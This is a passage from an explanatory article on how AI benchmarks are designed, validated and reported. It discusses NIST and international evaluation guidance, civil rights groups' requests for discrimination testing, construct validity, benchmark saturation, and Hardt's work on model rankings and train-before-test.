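The two sources of uncertainty are the ones in Miller's formula. Burnell and colleagues had asked for item-level results in 2023. NIST marks some practices as "emerging", including releasing transcripts and measuring worst-case behavior. It asked readers which of the other practices are already established, and when benchmarks are less useful than other kinds of evaluation.

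NIST also warns that a statistical analysis may leave out the effects of prompt format and test environment. An evaluator who follows the advice on uncertainty can still report a margin of error that is much too narrow, because formulas based on test items and repeated runs don't include these effects.

Comments closed on March 31, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version. In August it released another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organizations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. In November NIST announced a further draft in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until February 22. "SI" apparently stands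 for superintelligence, and uplift usually means how much a system improves people's ability to do a task.

### What civil rights groups wanted NIST to add

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an American civil rights organization, and 17 other groups support NIST's effort but think the draft leaves too much open at the first stage, when evaluators choose what to measure. Before writing its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), NFHA tried the draft out on language models that recommend houses to buyers. It looked for racial bias and for steering, which means directing buyers toward or away from neighborhoods because of their race. It concluded that the first stage involves the highest-stakes decisions, and that without guidance on civil rights "even a well-executed evaluation can miss the harms that matter most".

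The groups want evaluators in fields such as housing, lending and employment to test for two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means the model responds differently to identical requests from people of different races or other legally protected groups. *Disparate impact* means outcomes are worse for one group even if the model treats identical requests alike. For example, a model that ignores race but sends every buyer with a low credit score to neighborhoods with poor schools would pass a test that changes only the buyer's race. But if one group has lower scores on average, a larger share of its members would end up near poor schools. A benchmark that checks only whether the houses match the buyer's budget would detect neither problem.

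The letter also asks NIST to recommend reporting results for each protected group, monitoring after release, and involving legal and compliance staff. It requests advice on what to do when an evaluation finds harm. Two of its points come from practical experience. People who read the raw housing data found invented facts and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. The alliance also realized that an evaluation would break if the company behind its judge model withdrew the model.

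The letter gives no figures from the housing test, so readers can't tell how much bias the alliance found. Its main objection doesn't depend on those figures, because an evaluator could define an objective, calculate every interval correctly and publish all the item-level data without ever testing for discrimination. Several of the requests are for NIST to "require" something, which it can't do with voluntary guidelines. The groups' proposal for stricter standards in high-stakes fields is easier to adopt as advice, and it fits the view of Salaudeen and colleagues that evidence should increase with the harm a mistake could do.

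The Princeton researchers wanted evaluators to make reliability an objective alongside capability. They proposed measuring the severity of an agent's failures as well as its consistency, since an average counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as one failure each. They read transcripts and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench, which the final scores could not have shown. They also suggested that evaluators say whether a result supports *augmentation*, in which a person checks the agent's work, or full automation, since an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough for augmentation but not for full automation.

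An error in the answer key can make an agent look overconfident as well as less accurate, because a confident right answer is marked wrong. This is another reason to check answer keys. When researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from τ-bench, nearly every agent's measured ability to predict its own success improved.

### What the international network asks, and what it leaves out

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the AAIMES Network), which brings together nine countries and the European Union, published its own guide, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. The guide is for outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks with automatic marking. The network builds on NIST's work, and its guide links to NIST's initial draft.

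The network explicitly asks evaluators to define the construct and to justify the claim that the test measures it. They should:

- give a precise definition that they can put into practice, and state what it leaves out
- measure any components separately, or in a way that keeps them from distorting the result
- explain why the tasks and metrics fit the definition
- compare the benchmark with existing tests of similar things
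- discuss the benchmark's limitations

These requests closely resemble Bean and colleagues' 2025 checklist, so academic advice on validity has reached government guidance quickly. Evaluators should also record whether each candidate benchmark measures the construct directly, is only related to it, or predicts an outcome they care about.

The network also warns that evaluators who automate marking may end up measuring what a machine can mark rather than what they wanted to know. GSM8K's exact-match rule, for example, checks the final number, which is easier to check than the reasoning that led to it. The network therefore wants evaluators to treat automation as a separate decision and to compare the automatic marks with human ones on a representative sample.

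The network also advises evaluators not to adjust their prompts on the same items they use for the final score. Its rule of thumb is to use two to five items for exploring, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the reported result, though it says the number of items usually matters more than the percentages. The split prevents an evaluator from choosing a prompt that happens to suit the test, but it makes the score less precise because fewer items count towards it. A score of 80% on all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond has a margin of error of about 5.6 points, compared with about 11 points on a quarter of them. For a benchmark this small, it would make sense to tune on a different set of similar questions and keep all 198 for the result.

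The network's guide does not cover how to build an evaluation, test agents or interpret results. The last omission is the most serious for validity, which Messick considers a property of how scores are interpreted, not of the test. An evaluator could follow every step in the guide, report 85% on GPQA with a correct interval, and still claim that the model reasons like a scientist. The network reduces this risk by asking for the definition in advance, which it says limits the claims that evaluators can make from the results. NIST's draft addresses the problem directly by asking evaluators to report qualified claims, so users of the network's guide would benefit from reading that part of the draft too.

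Publishing a guide doesn't show that anyone follows it. Both documents are voluntary, and neither includes a way to count the evaluators who define their constructs or justify their benchmarks.

### How developers present their scores

Developers used to establish what their models could do mainly in peer-reviewed papers. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) observe in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that developers now do so mainly in press releases and company blog posts, where they highlight results on benchmarks they have selected. Nobody outside the company has a journal reviewer's power to ask for a definition or a confidence interval before a blog post appears.

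The audit by Reuel and colleagues found that the collected records of these results are sparse. Developers still often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias.

The companies employ people who understand the problem. The position paper by Wallach and colleagues has 20 authors, 17 of whom work at Microsoft Research, and one of its examples comes from their own work in industry. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified for faulty tests and contamination, which are easier to agree on than a definition of programming ability. Developers therefore seem more willing to check whether the items work than to say what the total score measures.

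The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network uses "external validity" to mean that test results carry over to real conditions. The requirements do not name construct validity, but a developer that has to show that its results carry over to real use will find it hard to avoid saying what the test is supposed to measure.

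### Six objections and how well the replies hold up

Wallach and colleagues list six objections they have heard in conversations about evaluation and answer each one. The last column gives an assessment of what remains of each objection after their answer.

| Objection | Their reply | What remains of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Current tests are flawed, but they kind of work and everyone uses them | That is no longer enough now that people rely on these systems in so many real settings | It holds for rough comparisons in research, but not for decisions about use |
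| I already think about my assumptions | Then the framework adds little work, and writing the assumptions down lets others check them | The work is greater than the reply suggests |
| I already check my results against labeled data | That covers only one narrow kind of validity | Very little |
| AI evaluation isn't social science | Many of the things evaluators measure involve people and society | It holds for outcomes that anyone can measure directly, such as a program's speed |
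| I have no time, money or desire to talk to social scientists | The framework works without them, though consulting them is wise when the stakes are high | The cost remains in exactly those cases |
| Getting the field to adopt this will be a lot of work | "Correct", but so will any other way of improving matters | All of it |

The reply about labeled data is convincing. For example, a classifier could match StereoSet's labels perfectly and still repeat their mistakes, such as the one about Afghanistan. Wallach and colleagues add that commonly used labels haven't necessarily been validated.

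The reply about assumptions is too optimistic. Experts in the study by Agarwal and colleagues needed 15 hours per construct. At that rate, a team with ten constructs would use several weeks of an expert's time before writing any items. That may be worth it for a test used to decide which patients to see first, but a student comparing two training methods could reasonably decline.

The first objection is the hardest to answer, because Wallach and colleagues mostly cite widespread awareness that current evaluations have serious limitations. They don't present a case in which a better-defined measure led to a better decision than the benchmark it replaced. They also say they aren't suggesting that better measurements will inevitably improve how people develop, use or regulate AI. A skeptic can accept every criticism of today's benchmarks and still ask what the extra work would change.

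### Whether validation can keep up

Good benchmarks can become useless for comparing leading models before anyone has had time to validate them. The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. The Oxford trial of medical advice took longer than those 14 months to get from its last participant to publication. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* cites a 2026 study which found that close to half of widely used benchmarks no longer separate the leading models.

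New tests are also hard to make. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes that raising scores is expensive, but that developers know much better how to do that than how to create meaningful benchmarks at the frontier. A team with a year and a small budget may prefer writing the next set of hard problems to studying the last one.

A definition can outlast the test items written for it. Wallach and colleagues compare separating the definition from the test to the design of the IBM System/360 computers in the 1960s, when engineers specified the machine's logical structure separately from its physical construction. Similarly, an evaluator can define multi-step reasoning once and use that definition for several generations of problems. When the old problems become too easy, the evaluator writes longer ones under the same definition,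 or changes the definition openly.

Many checks are also quick. Submitting an empty answer to the τ-bench checker would have revealed its main fault in minutes. An evaluator who has kept the item-level results can compute paired differences and intervals without new runs. A team can also use the outputs that Desai and colleagues released to compare a new test with dozens of old ones.

Saturation also matters less for some claims than for others. A test on which the leading models all score 97% can no longer rank them, but the score may still be good evidence that they can solve such problems. Validity then matters even more for what people conclude from the score. Wallach and colleagues note that FrontierMath's creators relate it to AI's potential contributions to mathematical research. Researchers can examine that link by comparing models' scores with the results those models later produced,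 including older models with low scores.

The objection still applies to studies of people. A trial with patients or a blind review by software maintainers takes months, and it has to test particular models. Evaluators also can't avoid the human work by letting one model judge another. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, by Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, explains that statistical methods can use a small number of human labels to correct a biased judge. But when the models being tested are at least as good as the judge, even the best such method at most halves the number of human labels needed for a given precision, so an evaluator who would otherwise need 1,000 labels would still need at least 500.

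### What Hardt argues about rankings

A test can rank models correctly even if its scores are wrong. If it inflates every model's score by five points, the best model still comes first. Someone who only wants to know which of two training methods is better might therefore not need construct validity at all.

In image recognition, there is good evidence that model rankings stay much the same on new datasets. Koyejo describes a 2019 study in which Recht and colleagues collected fresh test images for ImageNet by the original method. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed. Hardt reports a stronger result with ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to differ as much as possible from ImageNet while matching its size. The main ImageNet-era designs, trained from scratch on ImageNot, ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

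Hardt concludes that rankings, not scores, are the main scientific product of machine-learning benchmarks. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because researchers ignored the statistical advice to lock test sets away, reused them for years, and still made real progress.

Hardt does not defend current language-model leaderboards. He lists and accepts the usual criticisms, including gaming, bias and poor transfer to the real world. He also says that the stability of rankings in the ImageNet era does not extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks for language models. According to the introduction to Quanta Magazine's October 2026 interview, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, Hardt thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but not beyond repair.

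Hardt says rankings of language models are less stable than rankings of ImageNet models. One reason he gives is that ImageNet models all trained on the same images, but each language model trains on text its developer selected, which may contain more or less material that resembles the test. A weaker model can rank higher because it trained on more of this material.

The other reason is that combining tasks is like combining votes, and no method of doing so is free of problems. Suppose that two strong models, A and B, take three tasks. A comes first on two of them and B on one, so A has the better average rank (1.33 against 1.67). Then two weaker models, C and D, join the comparison:

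| Model | Rank on task 1 | Rank on task 2 | Rank on task 3 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed any of its answers. Averaging the scores themselves would avoid this problem, but it would give more influence to tasks with widely spread scores. According to Hardt, a benchmark with more diverse tasks is necessarily more sensitive to irrelevant changes of this kind.

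### Giving every model the same preparation

Hardt's group has tested a remedy for unequal preparation. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) compared 61 open models on 24 benchmarks. They first tested the models as they were. They then gave every model the same extra training on each benchmark's training questions and tested it on the separate test questions. This meant training 61 × 24 = 1,464 versions.

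Without the extra training, the rankings from two benchmarks had an average Kendall's τ of 0.52, so they ordered about one in four pairs of models differently. With it, the average rose to 0.76, or about one pair in eight. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The two mathematics benchmarks, one of which was GSM8K, went from 0.55 to 0.84. NQ-Open, a test of factual questions without answer options, had the lowest agreement with the others, at 0.23, which rose to 0.74.

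This is good evidence that preparation causes much of the disagreement, though the extra training also teaches each model the answer format, so some of the improvement may come from removing method effects. The evidence is also limited because no model has more than 14 billion parameters and most of the benchmarks are multiple choice. Zhang and colleagues also dropped six benchmarks that behaved oddly in training, for example because more than a fifth of the models did not improve on them. The remedy was most likely to fail on those six.

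The method measures what Zhang and colleagues call a model's potential, which a company needs to know if it plans to train the model further for its own task. Someone who will use a chatbot as it comes needs to know how well it works now, and a model already trained for the test may be the better choice for that person. The method also requires access to train every model, which outsiders often don't have for the leading commercial ones.

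The higher agreement also makes it harder to say what each benchmark measures. After the extra training, benchmarks from different fields often agreed nearly as well as benchmarks from the same field. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, convergent validity rose but discriminant validity fell. One component accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and it tracked how much computing was used to train the models. If a medical test and a grammar test rank models in the same order, the ranking helps in picking a strong model but isn't evidence of a specifically medical or grammatical ability.

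Even a ranking depends on a sound scoring rule. In February 2025 Hugging Face found that its Open LLM Leaderboard had been rejecting some correct answers to hard mathematics problems because of their format. According to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions. The average score rose by 4.66 points, the top 20 on that benchmark changed substantially, and some models moved more than 200 places on the overall leaderboard. The order changed because the old rule had penalized some models more than others, depending on how they wrote their answers.

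A ranking can therefore still guide research without a full account of the construct if the models had similar preparation and the scoring treats them alike. It can't show that the top-ranked model is good enough for a task. The order may also change on a different kind of task, as Alaa and colleagues found when they moved from medical exam questions to hospital cases.

### Who pays when a benchmark misleads

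Koyejo, a Stanford researcher who also worked on the framework of Salaudeen and colleagues, thinks the two sides are arguing about different uses of the same score. A developer can use a benchmark to see whether a change has improved a model. A hospital or regulator wants assurance that the model is fit for use. Education researchers have long called the first use formative evaluation and the second summative. In interviews that Koyejo cites, academics found public benchmarks suitable for tracking research, while people who worked on products and policy often found them inadequate for substantive decisions.

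A research team that follows a misleading benchmark wastes one of its own training runs, but if a model passes a misleading test and goes on sale, the consequences fall on users who had no part in choosing the test. A company that distrusts a benchmark can run a pilot before it commits. A regulator often cannot, and the companies it regulates will train their models to pass whatever test it writes into the rules.

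Developers have adopted the easier checks more readily than the more demanding ones, partly because of who benefits. Fixing a broken test helps a developer's own engineers, who use it to guide their work. A study of whether scores predict results for patients would mostly help other people, and it might show that an advertised score means less than it seems to. A high score brings the developer publicity whether or not anyone does such a study.

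Customers do little to correct this. In a talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026), the speaker describes a concern raised by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy about Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the reply they prefer. Karpathy's concern is that teams may be building models that do better on Arena, with more bullet points and emojis, instead of better models. Buyers need help choosing, and recognizing a popular leaderboard takes much less time than examining its methods, so they rely on its popularity instead of checking its validity. This is one speaker's account, and it doesn't show how common the practice is.

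Some industries have certificates because regulators insisted on them. The Princeton University researchers point out that the makers of an aircraft system must show that it meets a reliability target before it enters service, and that the target depends on how serious a failure would be. Koyejo also cites medical devices, but knows of no general certificate for systems as open-ended as language models. Anyone who designs one will need evidence that test results predict how a model behaves in real use.
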